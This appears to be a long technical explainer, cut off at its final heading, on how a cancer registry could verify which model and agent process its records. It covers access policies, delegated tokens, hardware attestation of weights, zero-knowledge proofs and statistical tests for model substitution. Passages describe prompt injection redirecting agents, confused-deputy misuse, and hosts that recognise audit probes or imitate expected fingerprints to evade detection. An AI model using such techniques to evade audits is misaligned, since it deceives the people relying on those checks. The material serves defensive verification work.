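In both methods, a program compares the evidence with a rule. The rule below is in the style of Cedar, a language for access policies. It assumes that the signed evidence includes a hash of the model's weights.

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"read_report",
  resource
) when {
  context.image_hash == "52d8...1fa6" &&
  context.weights_hash == "9c41...e07b" &&
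  context.host_owner == "contracted company" &&
  context.debug_mode == false &&
  context.user == "lung project epidemiologist" &&
  context.purpose == "tumour staging" &&
  resource.kind == "pathology report" &&
  resource.cancer_site == "lung" &&
  context.quote_age_minutes <= 10 &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-11T18:00:00Z")
};
```

The symbol && means "and", so a single failed condition is enough for a refusal. Cedar also refuses anything that no rule permits. Two requests arrive on Thursday 10 December, 25 minutes apart:

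| Condition | Where the registry gets the fact | Request at 10:15 | Request at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hardware quote, and the hash of the weights | Approved image, version 3 | Approved image, version 3 |
| Host | The company's certificate; the debug flag in the quote | Company's server, debug off | Company's server, debug off |
| User | The registry's own login system | Epidemiologist | Epidemiologist |
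| Purpose | The agent's declaration | Tumour staging | Tumour staging |
| Records | The registry's database | Lung cancer report | Breast cancer report |
| Time | The registry's clock | Quote 4 minutes old, project open | Quote 2 minutes old, project open |
| Decision | | Permit | Refuse |

The registry can refuse the agent's request for the breast cancer report without finding out whether the epidemiologist mistyped a filter or a prompt injection redirected the agent.

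The conditions rest on evidence of very different quality. The registry can check its own clock and database, and a chip signs the software measurements, but nothing verifies the declared purpose. An agent that wants lung cancer reports for some other use can declare "tumour staging" and pass, so the purpose condition mostly serves to record false declarations. The software condition also needs upkeep, because every security update to the virtual machine changes the image hash. The registry has to add the new hash before the company installs the update, or the policy will refuse the approved agent.

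### When agents call other agents

Suppose the epidemiologist asks agent A, an assistant at the registry, for the stages of this year's lung cancers. A passes the reports to agent B, which is version 3 at the company. The staging rules change every few years, so B consults agent C, a small service that looks up which edition applied on a given date. C needs a patient's date of diagnosis and requests it from the registry's records service.

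If each agent passed along the epidemiologist's token, the records service would log the request as the epidemiologist's. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) describes a web page tricking an agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning. Investigators who check the logs see a legitimate employee running a legitimate export.

OAuth has had an alternative, called token exchange, since January 2020. At each step the calling agent swaps the token it received for a new one, which names both the person who delegated the task and the agent now acting. With such a token, the records service can check that:

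- the registry's authorization server signed the token, which has not expired;
- the caller holds C's private key, if the token names one;
- C is acting for the epidemiologist;
- the token covers this patient's date of diagnosis.

The token can also list B and A as earlier actors, but the standard treats that list as information only. The service is supposed to decide based on the person and the current actor, so it can't use the list to refuse a request because B was running version 4. The authorization server has to catch that earlier, by requiring a quote from B when B requests a token for C. No party in the chain can verify from the tokens that A understood what the epidemiologist wanted.

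Permissions should shrink at each exchange, so the authorization server must refuse any exchange that would grant more than the incoming token allows. For example, the epidemiologist might be allowed to read 40,000 lung cancer reports, while A can read only the 3,000 from this year, B can read a batch of 50 for ten minutes, and C can read one date for one minute. An attacker who takes over C, which may well be the least carefully guarded of the three, then gets only one date. If A and B had passed along the original token unchanged, the attacker would get all 40,000 reports.

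C may also have broad permissions because it serves many customers, so an agent with almost none could get C to fetch data that the agent isn't allowed to access itself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to limit C to what both its own permissions and the caller's allow.

NIST names Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry a task's context along the chain and reduce authority as it goes. The Internet Engineering Task Force is at an early stage of its work on tracing delegation. Flanagan reports that its November meeting included a "Birds of a Feather" session on the subject, a format the organisation uses to explore a topic before it sets up a working group.

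### Checking another organisation's agent

*Data holders rarely see what a partner's agent is running.* In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe a system they built that lets one organisation check the model and tools behind another's agent. In October, they looked at several open-source tools for governing agents and found none that allowed this.

In one design, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can write an agent's approved model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions into the agent's identity token. Each request must carry a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. Further rules apply whenever an agent reads or writes a database. For example, a rule may let one organisation's agent read another's records but never change them.

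Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack on five language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They generally ran each attack 75 times and had a panel of models judge whether the system had stopped it. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the approved model for another | 0% | 100% |
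| Altering the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Getting an agent to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The model swap is the same problem the registry faces. The substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job it was given, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks added about 174 microseconds to a request.

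The registry can learn little from the test about a dishonest company, though. The simulation ran in one process without hardware attestation, and that process both read the name of the running model and compared it with the approved one. In the version Nguyen and Husain released, the machine hosting the agent sends the report, and they acknowledge that a compromised host can send a false one. The registry would have to replace that report with evidence rooted in hardware. It would also have to set its own approved values, because the company's certificate authority could legitimately approve version 4.

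Most of the five models are small and old, so the rates that depended on a model refusing an attack may not apply to current models. The 100% rate for model swaps doesn't depend on the model, because ordinary code makes the comparison.

### NIST's agent identity project

The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents, starting inside enterprises. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, the paper lists OpenID Connect, which adds proof of a user's identity to OAuth; SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems; and Next Generation Access Control, which represents permissions as a graph of users, objects and their attributes. None of these is a format for hardware attestation, although the paper invited other suggestions. An organisation that followed the list would know which registered agent was calling and for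 whom, but would need something else to establish which weights the agent was using.

The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November conference talk. NIST's August post drew on those responses and criticised how people in organisations lend agents their own passwords, which makes it impossible to tell afterwards who did what. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it.

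The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. Attackers exploit tired users by sending login prompts until somebody taps "approve", and an agent that constantly asks for permission trains its user to approve requests out of the same fatigue. If the registry asked the epidemiologist to confirm each of 3,000 reports, she would probably stop reading the prompts well before the end.

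A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the latest output listed on the project's page, summarises the comments on the concept paper. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, published it on a new resource hub. The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The centre now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. It has not yet built the demonstration, and the page still describes the project as a potential one.

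### Permission for one action at a time

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes giving an AI agent no standing authority over important actions, an approach modelled on how institutions treat doctors. A pharmacist filling a prescription for a controlled drug needs the doctor to have a valid licence and the patient record to be verified, but doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, the agent could plan freely but would have to present signed evidence each time it tries to act.

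The agent declares what it intends to do, and a central hub replies with a random identifier for that one action and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects the evidence from independent services, each of which checks one fact and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or issues a token limited to that action. It then adds the decision to a log that reveals later tampering. The agent can't reuse evidence from another action, because the identifier wouldn't match.

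In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to prescribe a controlled drug. Separate services supply the patient's record, the result of a drug interaction check and the status of the prescriber's licence. A tool that monitored only the agent's behaviour could not detect a lapsed licence if the prescription was well formed.

For the registry, the separate services might be an ethics board that confirms the project's approval, a database of patients who have opted out, and a verifier that checks the server's quote. With one signed statement from each service per report, 300,000 reports would require 900,000 statements. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the overhead of collecting evidence makes the method a poor fit for routine, high-volume work. The registry could declare each batch of reports as a single action, but a patient who opted out after the check would stay in the batch until the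 evidence expired.

The slogan in his title doesn't quite suit the registry. A prescription has the same effect whichever model wrote it, so it makes sense to check the facts around it and ignore the model. When an agent reads a record, the main risk depends on what software receives the information. A hub that ignored the agent's identity would give the reports to version 4 if it supplied the required evidence. The registry would therefore have to require evidence of the software's identity too. The design could support this, since it already accepts TEE attestation as proof that an agent ran approved code for a calculation.

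Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent can pursue a harmful goal through a series of individually legitimate steps. Keys and tokens have the same weakness.

### What each design has to trust

| Design | What the registry must trust | What happens if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | The chip makers, the verifier, the keyserver, and whoever reviewed the approved software | An attacker can read everything encrypted with the released keys |
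| Workload identity and tokens | The authorization server's signing key, and the source of the evidence about the software | An attacker with the signing key can write valid tokens for any record |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | The partner's certificate authority, and the machine that reports what the agent is running | A swapped model passes as the approved one |
| Evidence for each action | The hub, its rule, and every service that signs a fact | A false fact satisfies the condition it concerns |

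Key release works even if an attacker fully controls the company's storage and network, but it relies heavily on the approved software, which can do anything with the data once it has the key. Using tokens relies more on the registry's own authorization server, which is reasonable for an organisation that can guard a server better than it can review somebody else's code.

Salfeld-Nebgen spreads trust more widely. An attacker who steals the ethics board's key can forge an approval but still needs the other two statements. The hub remains a weak point because an attacker who controls it can skip the checks. Outsiders can, however, later verify the signatures in its log. Spreading trust also makes the system easier to interrupt. If each of the three services is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available at once only about 98.5% of the time.

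More signatories don't necessarily mean better evidence about the software, because the ethics board and the opt-out database have no information about what the company's server has loaded. Whichever design the registry chooses, the condition on the software depends on the hardware quote and on whether its measurements cover the model's weights.

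## Does the proof cover the model itself?

A standard hardware quote does not cover the model's weights. The processor measures the virtual machine at startup, before the program that runs the model reads the weights from disk. If the company puts version 4 in the folder where the program looks for version 3, the program loads it and the registers keep their approved values. The registry's policy required a hash of the weights, so someone has to build a system that supplies one.

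The proof may not cover the model's weights, even if they are encrypted. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes how a developer can ship encrypted weights inside the measured image or mount them from separate storage. With separate storage, the image hash is the same whichever weights are mounted. If a developer encrypted versions 3 and 4 of a model with the same key, the same attested program could decrypt either.

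### Tying the weights to the quote

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from TEEs, describes a fix called Modelwrap. Its method is to measure, at start-up, both the expected hash of the weights and the code that will enforce it:

1. A tool divides the weights and their configuration files into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash is left. Engineers call this structure a Merkle tree.
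2. The operator writes the root hash into the kernel's start-up settings, which the quote covers.
3. Each time the model server reads a block from disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result is wrong, the read fails and the server never receives the data.

The quote then establishes that the machine can't read any other data from that disk, even though the quote was signed before the weights loaded. Checking the developer's signature on the downloaded file is weaker, because a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk after the check.

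In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, the tree added about 0.8% to the size of the files. Building it for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, but the weights are loaded only when a server starts. After that, they are in GPU memory and the model runs at full speed.

Anyone can download a public model, build the tree and compare the root hash with the one in the quote. If the weights are secret, outsiders can only check whether the root hash stays the same from day to day. The registry can still compute the root hash itself, because it has the file it tested.

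### What else has to be measured

To pin down "version 3" as the registry tested it, the evidence would have to cover everything below.

| Component | What a change could do at the registry | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace version 3 with version 4 | At a new release |
| Adapter, a small file of extra weights from fine-tuning | Alter the answers while the main file stays the same | Between requests, on servers that hold several adapters |
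| Tokenizer, which converts text to numbers | Garble medical terms | At a new release |
| Numerical precision | Round the weights to save memory, at some cost in accuracy | When the server loads the model |
| Serving code | Cut long reports short, or write them to a log | At each software update |
| System prompt, the agent's standing instructions | Ask for summaries instead of stages | Whenever the company edits it |
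| Tools | Let the agent send email | At any time, if the tool runs on another server |
| Retrieved memory and conversation history | Bring in a prompt injection | At every request |

The precision of a model's weights is easy to overlook. Tinfoil warns that a provider might silently serve a quantized model, meaning one with rounded weights, or reduce the amount of text the model can take in when traffic is heavy. If the server rounds the weights after reading the file, dm-verity won't detect it, so the measured files must also include the one that sets the rounding.

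The registry can have the first five components fixed and measured before the machine receives any records. It could also fix the system prompt. Adapters are manageable if the approved serving code cannot load them. But the conversation history and retrieved memory are different for every report, so they can't have reference values in advance. The software can hash them as they arrive and add the hashes to a fresh quote, which lets the registry determine exactly what text the model received, but not whether that text was safe to read.

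Omissions of this kind have caused trouble in practice. WhatsApp built a feature that summarises users' messages inside TEEs so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch security audit, which found several vulnerabilities that compromised this privacy. Meta has patched them. The auditors concluded that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability.

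### A signed record of each operation

Reference values work for software that stays the same, but a model's inputs and outputs change with every request, so the registry would need a signed record of them. *PAL\*M*, a system from researchers at the University of Waterloo and Aalto University, produces such records on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

A requester names an operation, such as answering a prompt, and sends a challenge to show that the record is recent. Software in the confidential virtual machine loads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there, so the host can't replace them after they are hashed. The software then runs the operation, hashes the output, and obtains the GPU's attestation. Finally, it binds the hashes, the challenge, and the operation's name to the TDX quote, which also identifies the software that did the hashing.

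What gets hashed depends on the operation:

- For a single answer, the software hashes the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the answer.
- For a chat, it also hashes the whole conversation.
- For fine-tuning, it hashes the original model, the tokenizer, the training settings, the training data, any adapter, and the resulting model.

These records can be linked. Suppose the company fine-tunes version 3 on the registry's staging manual. One record connects version 3 and the manual to the new model's hash, and a later record connects that hash to an answer. The registry can follow the chain without receiving the new weights. The design has no separate entry for tools or a system prompt, but developers can add the further definitions an agent would need.

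A company could still run a prompt ten times and send the registry only the answer it liked. The paper suggests using challenges that expire or accepting only records of whole sessions, either of which would make discarded attempts easier to notice.

### Hashing data in any order

In fine-tuning, the training dataset may be too large for protected memory, so the software leaves it on an ordinary disk, which the host controls, and reads records as it needs them. The host could change a record between an initial hash of the dataset and its use in training, so the software has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and the registers' update rule would give a different result for each order.

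*PAL\*M* uses an incremental multiset hash, which doesn't depend on order. The software turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) mod q

where h(b) is the number for record b, M_b is how many times b occurs, and q is the prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. With the small prime 997, suppose three records become 12, 45 and 230. Their product is 124,200, which leaves a remainder of 572, and reading the third record first also gives 572. If the host alters that record and its number becomes 231, the result is 115. The real system uses a prime of 2,048 bits.

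The product doesn't depend on the order of the records, so a host could hand over record 9 when the software asked for record 4, then hand over record 4 later, without changing the product. Changing the order of training data can change the resulting model, so the software hashes each record together with the position it requested. A record in the wrong position then produces a different number.

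The method requires the software to read every record exactly once, which an agent doesn't do when it looks up 3 reports in a database of 300,000. For partial reading, the paper recommends a Merkle tree, where the work per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of records. A Merkle tree would suit an agent's retrieved memory better.

### What the formal verification establishes

The researchers modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol's possible runs for attacks. They covered datasets in protected memory and on disk, with either public or secret outputs in each case. The attacker in the model controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor.

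Tamarin confirmed that the protocol doesn't reveal the signing keys. It also confirmed that a verifier accepts a quote only if the quoting enclave signed it, the named virtual machine image was installed beforehand, the inputs entered protected memory, and the output came from running the stated operation on those inputs.

The proof covers the order of messages and relies on several assumptions. A single symbol, runOp, represents the whole calculation, so Tamarin did not examine the GPU's arithmetic or the Python code that hashes the files. The formal model treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit. The proof also doesn't establish whether the installed image is a good one, which the verifier has to decide from reference values. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware, denial of service, and side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.

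### What the records cost

The paper's summary puts the overhead below 11% for common operations, although its detailed results go slightly above that, to 11.2% for one evaluation and 11.4% for one chat session. The percentages are shares of the total running time:

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small model | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
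| Testing those models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing or describing a dataset | 0.02–0.4% | 38–43% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the software does with it. That is less than 1% of the 311 milliseconds per record that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B takes, but about 60% of the 4 milliseconds it takes to prepare a record.

Answering prompts uses almost no data, so the main overhead is hashing the model. Over a chat of 50 prompts, the overhead was 3.8% to 11.4%. For a single prompt it was 46% to 66%, but the way the paper calculates this figure understates the delay. Llama-3.1-8B took 43.3 seconds with a record and 14.5 seconds without one, about three times as long.

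Hashing that model's 15 gigabytes took 27 of those seconds. At the same speed, a 500-gigabyte model would take 15 minutes, so it would be better for the registry to use one record for a batch of several thousand reports, or a faster way to hash. The researchers also assumed that the weights fit in one GPU's memory and left records of training spread over several machines to future work.

### When the model is on another server

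In the cases so far, the model runs on the attested machine. Many agents instead send their text to a model that another company hosts. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs an OpenClaw bot in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The user can verify that the TEE is running exactly the right software. But the bot gets its answers from Claude through Anthropic's public interface, which is outside the TEE, so Anthropic can read everything the bot sends to it.

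The model's identity is lost at the same point. If the registry's agent worked like this, the quote would cover the code that requests "version 3" from the developer's server, but not the weights that produced the answer, so the registry would again be relying on a label to identify the model.

An attested program can close the gap by requiring an attestation quote from the next server and refusing to send anything if the check fails. The registry then verifies only the first program, whose code performs the next check. Each further server must be checked the same way, and the check on the last one must include a measurement of the model's weights. If any program in the chain logs a failed check but sends the records anyway, they go to an unverified machine.

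### An audit of Venice

Venice, a service that sells access to many models, has an encrypted option built in this way. In March, NEAR AI (2026), one of the companies behind it, announced that Venice was now "verifiably private". *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reports an August audit that found much less than that. Bednar, who maintains a program that people use to connect to the encrypted service, was a sympathetic examiner.

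A user's prompt travels in encrypted form to a gateway inside a TEE, which decrypts it. The gateway passes it to an attested router, and the router passes it to a machine with a GPU. Bednar verified this chain as far as the second hop and found these problems:

- The model weights and the software that serves them are outside the measured claims.
- The gateway runs a development version of its operating image and builds its own code as it starts, so the measurement doesn't fix the exact code.
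- Someone may have added a key that gives them full remote control of the gateway, and the attestation doesn't reveal whether they have.
- The gateway records its checks of the next machine, but Venice's route doesn't stop when a check fails.
- The settings permit logs that could expose pieces of failed requests.

Bednar still thinks this gives Venice's customers, who mostly want privacy, much better evidence than a promise not to keep logs. But the registry's rule is about the weights, so the first problem alone is enough reason to refuse.

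Model swaps do happen on such services. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests attested AI services every day, reports one on NEAR AI's service. On 5 May 2026, a user's software requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a Qwen model instead, without notice. The software caught the swap by comparing the supplied model's name with the one it had requested. This check works only if the service reports the substitute's name truthfully.

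### What Cohere and Apple document

The AI developer Cohere has an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in beta. A program on the customer's side checks the attestation of the CPU and GPU before it sends a prompt, and refuses to connect if any check fails. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what each register covers. On Intel machines, the registers cover the virtual firmware and its configuration, the kernel and operating system, and the serving software with its settings. The main disk image is protected by dm-verity, and a measured policy limits which programs can run.

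No entry in that list is a hash of the weights. Yet Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that any change to the model will change the measurements. Both can be true if one of the measured files contains the weights or a hash of them. The registry could then detect that the model had changed, but it would have to trace how Cohere built an approved value to learn which weights that value represents.

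That may be feasible because Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the software as open source and reproducible, so that an outsider can rebuild it and get the same measurements. Before sending Cohere any records, the registry should ask exactly which step ties the weights file to the quote.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from the company's devices, has a related purpose: it is meant to prove that Apple can't see the user's data. Gloria Z groups it with designs from WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that share this aim. In all of them, the user's software verifies a TEE and then encrypts its request to it. For outsiders to judge the software, the company also has to publish a log of what it runs or open the code to audit. A phone's owner can be satisfied with any model that keeps the request private, but the registry also needs the model to be its own tested version,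 which a privacy guarantee doesn't establish.

### How much confidential GPUs slow a model down

All of these services encrypt data passing between the CPU and GPU, which slows them down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by staff of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, a newer type than the H100. It compared the speed of each workload with the protection on and off.

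| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with software adapted to confidential mode | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, with unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the software communicates with the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, the model ran 2.4 times slower, and combining the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Some software also waits for each result to return through the encrypted channel before starting the next step, which leaves the GPU idle. NVIDIA's modifications remove that wait.

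Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It is heaviest while the model reads its input, so the percentage slowdown is smaller for long answers. On eight GPUs, with 1,024 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), the slowdown was about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% for answers of 256. A tumour stage is only a few tokens long, so the registry should probably expect a slowdown near 14%, which is still tolerable for a job that would otherwise take a week.

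The benchmark assumed the hardware was secure and did not time attestation or start-up. Checking or hashing the weights therefore adds overhead beyond what the benchmark measured, as it does in the *PAL\*M* results, whose baseline already included TDX.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

The company can also prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular set of weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights of version 3 without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that running the committed weights on this input produced this output. The registry can check the proof without seeing the weights.

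It may seem that the registry would have to repeat the whole calculation, but checking can be much cheaper. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that matrix A times matrix B equals C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The registry picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both come to (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the company had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with n rows and n columns, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps, while this check takes about n². If the registry draws the numbers in r from a large enough range, a false C almost never passes.

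A full proof system translates every step of the model into equations and similarly tests them at random points. The prover commits to all the intermediate values before it knows which points will be tested. The "zero-knowledge" part is an addition that keeps the weights hidden while the verifier checks the equations.

With such a proof, the registry no longer has to trust the chip makers, their certificates or the company's machine. Even an attacker with complete physical control of the server can't produce a valid proof for the wrong model. The registry still has to trust the mathematics behind the proof, the software that turns the model into equations, and the link between the commitment and the weights it tested.

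This used to take too much computation for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called it infeasible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an earlier preprint in which proving one token from an 8-billion-parameter model took 150 seconds on a single processor core. By August, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Its verifier needed at most 0.65 seconds per proof. But Attestable limited the input to about 16,000 tokens. It also rounded the matrix multiplications to whole numbers, so the registry would have to test the rounded model separately.

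On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that FlashProve generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on one H100. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference.

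That overhead is far more than the few percent for a confidential GPU, but it could be acceptable for a small job. If each of the registry's 300,000 reports has 1,000 tokens, and one GPU proves every token at FlashProve's speed, proving them all would take about 32 days. The registry could also request proofs for a random sample after it has received all the answers. If the company had used another model for 1% of the reports, a sample of 500 would include at least one of those reports more than 99% of the time.

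The larger problem for the registry is that a zero-knowledge proof comes with the answer, after the model has read the record. A registry that relied on these proofs alone would not learn that version 4 had read a patient's report until the company already had the report. The proof also doesn't hide the record from the company, which needs the readable text to run the model. The registry can check a quote before it sends the record, and withhold the record if the quote is wrong.

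## Can a model be identified from its answers alone?

Many companies that host models offer neither attestation nor zero-knowledge proofs. If the registry's contractor is one of them, the registry can judge which model it is using only from the model's answers. Those answers contain recognisable patterns, and researchers got much better at detecting them in 2026. Their tests often catch a host that swaps models carelessly, but work much less well against one that expects to be tested.

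### The problem as a statistical test

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the customer asked for. Hosts usually do it to save money, but they may also do it to cope with heavy traffic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and 11 failed. Two of the resellers claimed to sell access to GPT-5 but returned answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

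A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and one odd answer proves little. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, therefore compare probabilities. They write P(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x, and test two hypotheses:

- Honest host: P_actual(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x) for every prompt x
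- Substitution: the two differ for some prompt x

The auditor needs answers from the service and usually also reference answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The registry has the weights of version 3, so it could rent a GPU for an hour to produce the reference answers. A good test rarely flags an honest host and has high power, meaning a high probability of flagging a host that substitutes another model.

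*AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes evidence from fingerprints, which are patterns already in a model's behavior, from evidence from watermarks, which are patterns somebody adds deliberately. Most of the tests below look for fingerprints.

### The 2025 baseline

The simplest test, identity prompting, is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four models such questions 500 times each. The answers usually gave the correct family name and developer, but not the model's size or whether the host had rounded its weights. The researchers then gave three of the models a system prompt stating that they were Llama, made by Meta. Most answers followed the prompt, although a model occasionally answered that Mistral had trained it.

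An output classifier is a separate program trained to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell four models from copies with weights rounded to 8 bits. After training on 10,000 answers from each version, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance.

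Comparing a service's answers word for word with a local copy's can fail to identify the model, even if the service removes the randomness by always choosing the likeliest token. Over 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because different hardware and software round numbers differently.

Model equality testing compares two sets of answers statistically. It counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position, and computes

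D = (average match within set A) + (average match within set B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose version 3 stages a borderline report as II 70% of the time and III 30% of the time, while the substitute splits 60% to 40%. Two answers match with probability 0.58 within version 3, 0.52 within the substitute and 0.54 between them, so D is 0.02. If the company sends only 20% of requests to the substitute, the combined answers split 68% to 32% and D falls by a factor of 25, to 0.0008.

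Cai and colleagues saw this loss of power in practice. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest service. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy.

Token probabilities are stronger evidence. Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, and a trusted copy of the model should give nearly the same probabilities. Cai and colleagues considered comparing them the best software method, sensitive enough to reveal rounded weights. But the probabilities also varied with the type of GPU and the version of the serving software, and a host can stop disclosing them. Four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed disclosed none in March 2025.

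### How many probes catch a partial swap?

Suppose the company sends a random 5% of requests to version 4, and the registry has probes, or test questions, that always expose the swap if they reach version 4. One probe misses the swap with probability 0.95, and 59 probes all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048, so the registry has about a 95% chance of catching the company.

Real probes are less decisive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a more general formula. The chance of at least one telltale answer in m probes is at least

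1 − (1 − εq)^m

where ε is the share of requests swapped and q is the chance that the substitute's answer gives it away. If q is one half, the registry needs 119 probes instead of 59.

Some answers will look suspicious even when a company has not swapped its model. If 1% of version 3's answers do, a registry that raised the alarm at the first one would have a 45% chance of accusing an honest company within 59 probes. The registry therefore has to wait for several suspicious answers, so it misses more swaps.

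Zhang, Zhang and Qin built an audit called IRIS that uses prompts for random digits or bits, because models have different biases when they generate them. They tested it by mixing real answers from 17 models to imitate a host that answers some requests with a different model. The table compares IRIS with perfect probes.

| Share of requests swapped | Caught by 80 perfect probes | Caught by 80 IRIS probes |
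|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 30% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

These averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which the researchers had marked beforehand as too hard to tell apart. The false-alarm rate was about 2%.

IRIS also improves on the 2025 results for rounded weights, at least for heavier rounding. With a threshold that about 5% of honest answers would cross, it flagged 35% of answers from a 4-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and all answers from a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter model.

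Such probes can use as little as one output token per query. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints models from their one-word answers to prompts such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Bruckner found that a flagship model sold under a proprietary brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

### When the company recognises the probes

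The calculation with 59 probes assumes that the company is as likely to swap a probe as any other request. If the company recognises every probe, it can send the probes to version 3 and all the patient reports to version 4, and no number of probes will reveal the swap. Recognising only some of the probes also helps. If the company swaps 5% of ordinary requests but recognises nine probes in ten, only 0.5% of the probes reach the substitute, and the chance of detecting it with 59 probes falls to about 26%.

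A request for 16 random bits is easy to spot. Zhang, Zhang and Qin trained a simple text filter that recognised all 13 of their plain probes and three of four disguised ones. A second filter looked for bare strings of bits in the answers, but they could get past it by asking for the bits inside a made-up device log. They still regard the main unsolved threat as a host that can recognise what such a request is for. They also cite researchers who fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint an auditor expects.

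The registry can disguise its checks better by mixing reports that its staff have already staged into ordinary batches, where they look like any other work. But a tumour stage is only a few tokens long, and version 4 would usually give the same stage. The registry could therefore ask for a paragraph of explanation with each stage, which would give a statistical test more text to analyse.

### Tests that allow for honest differences

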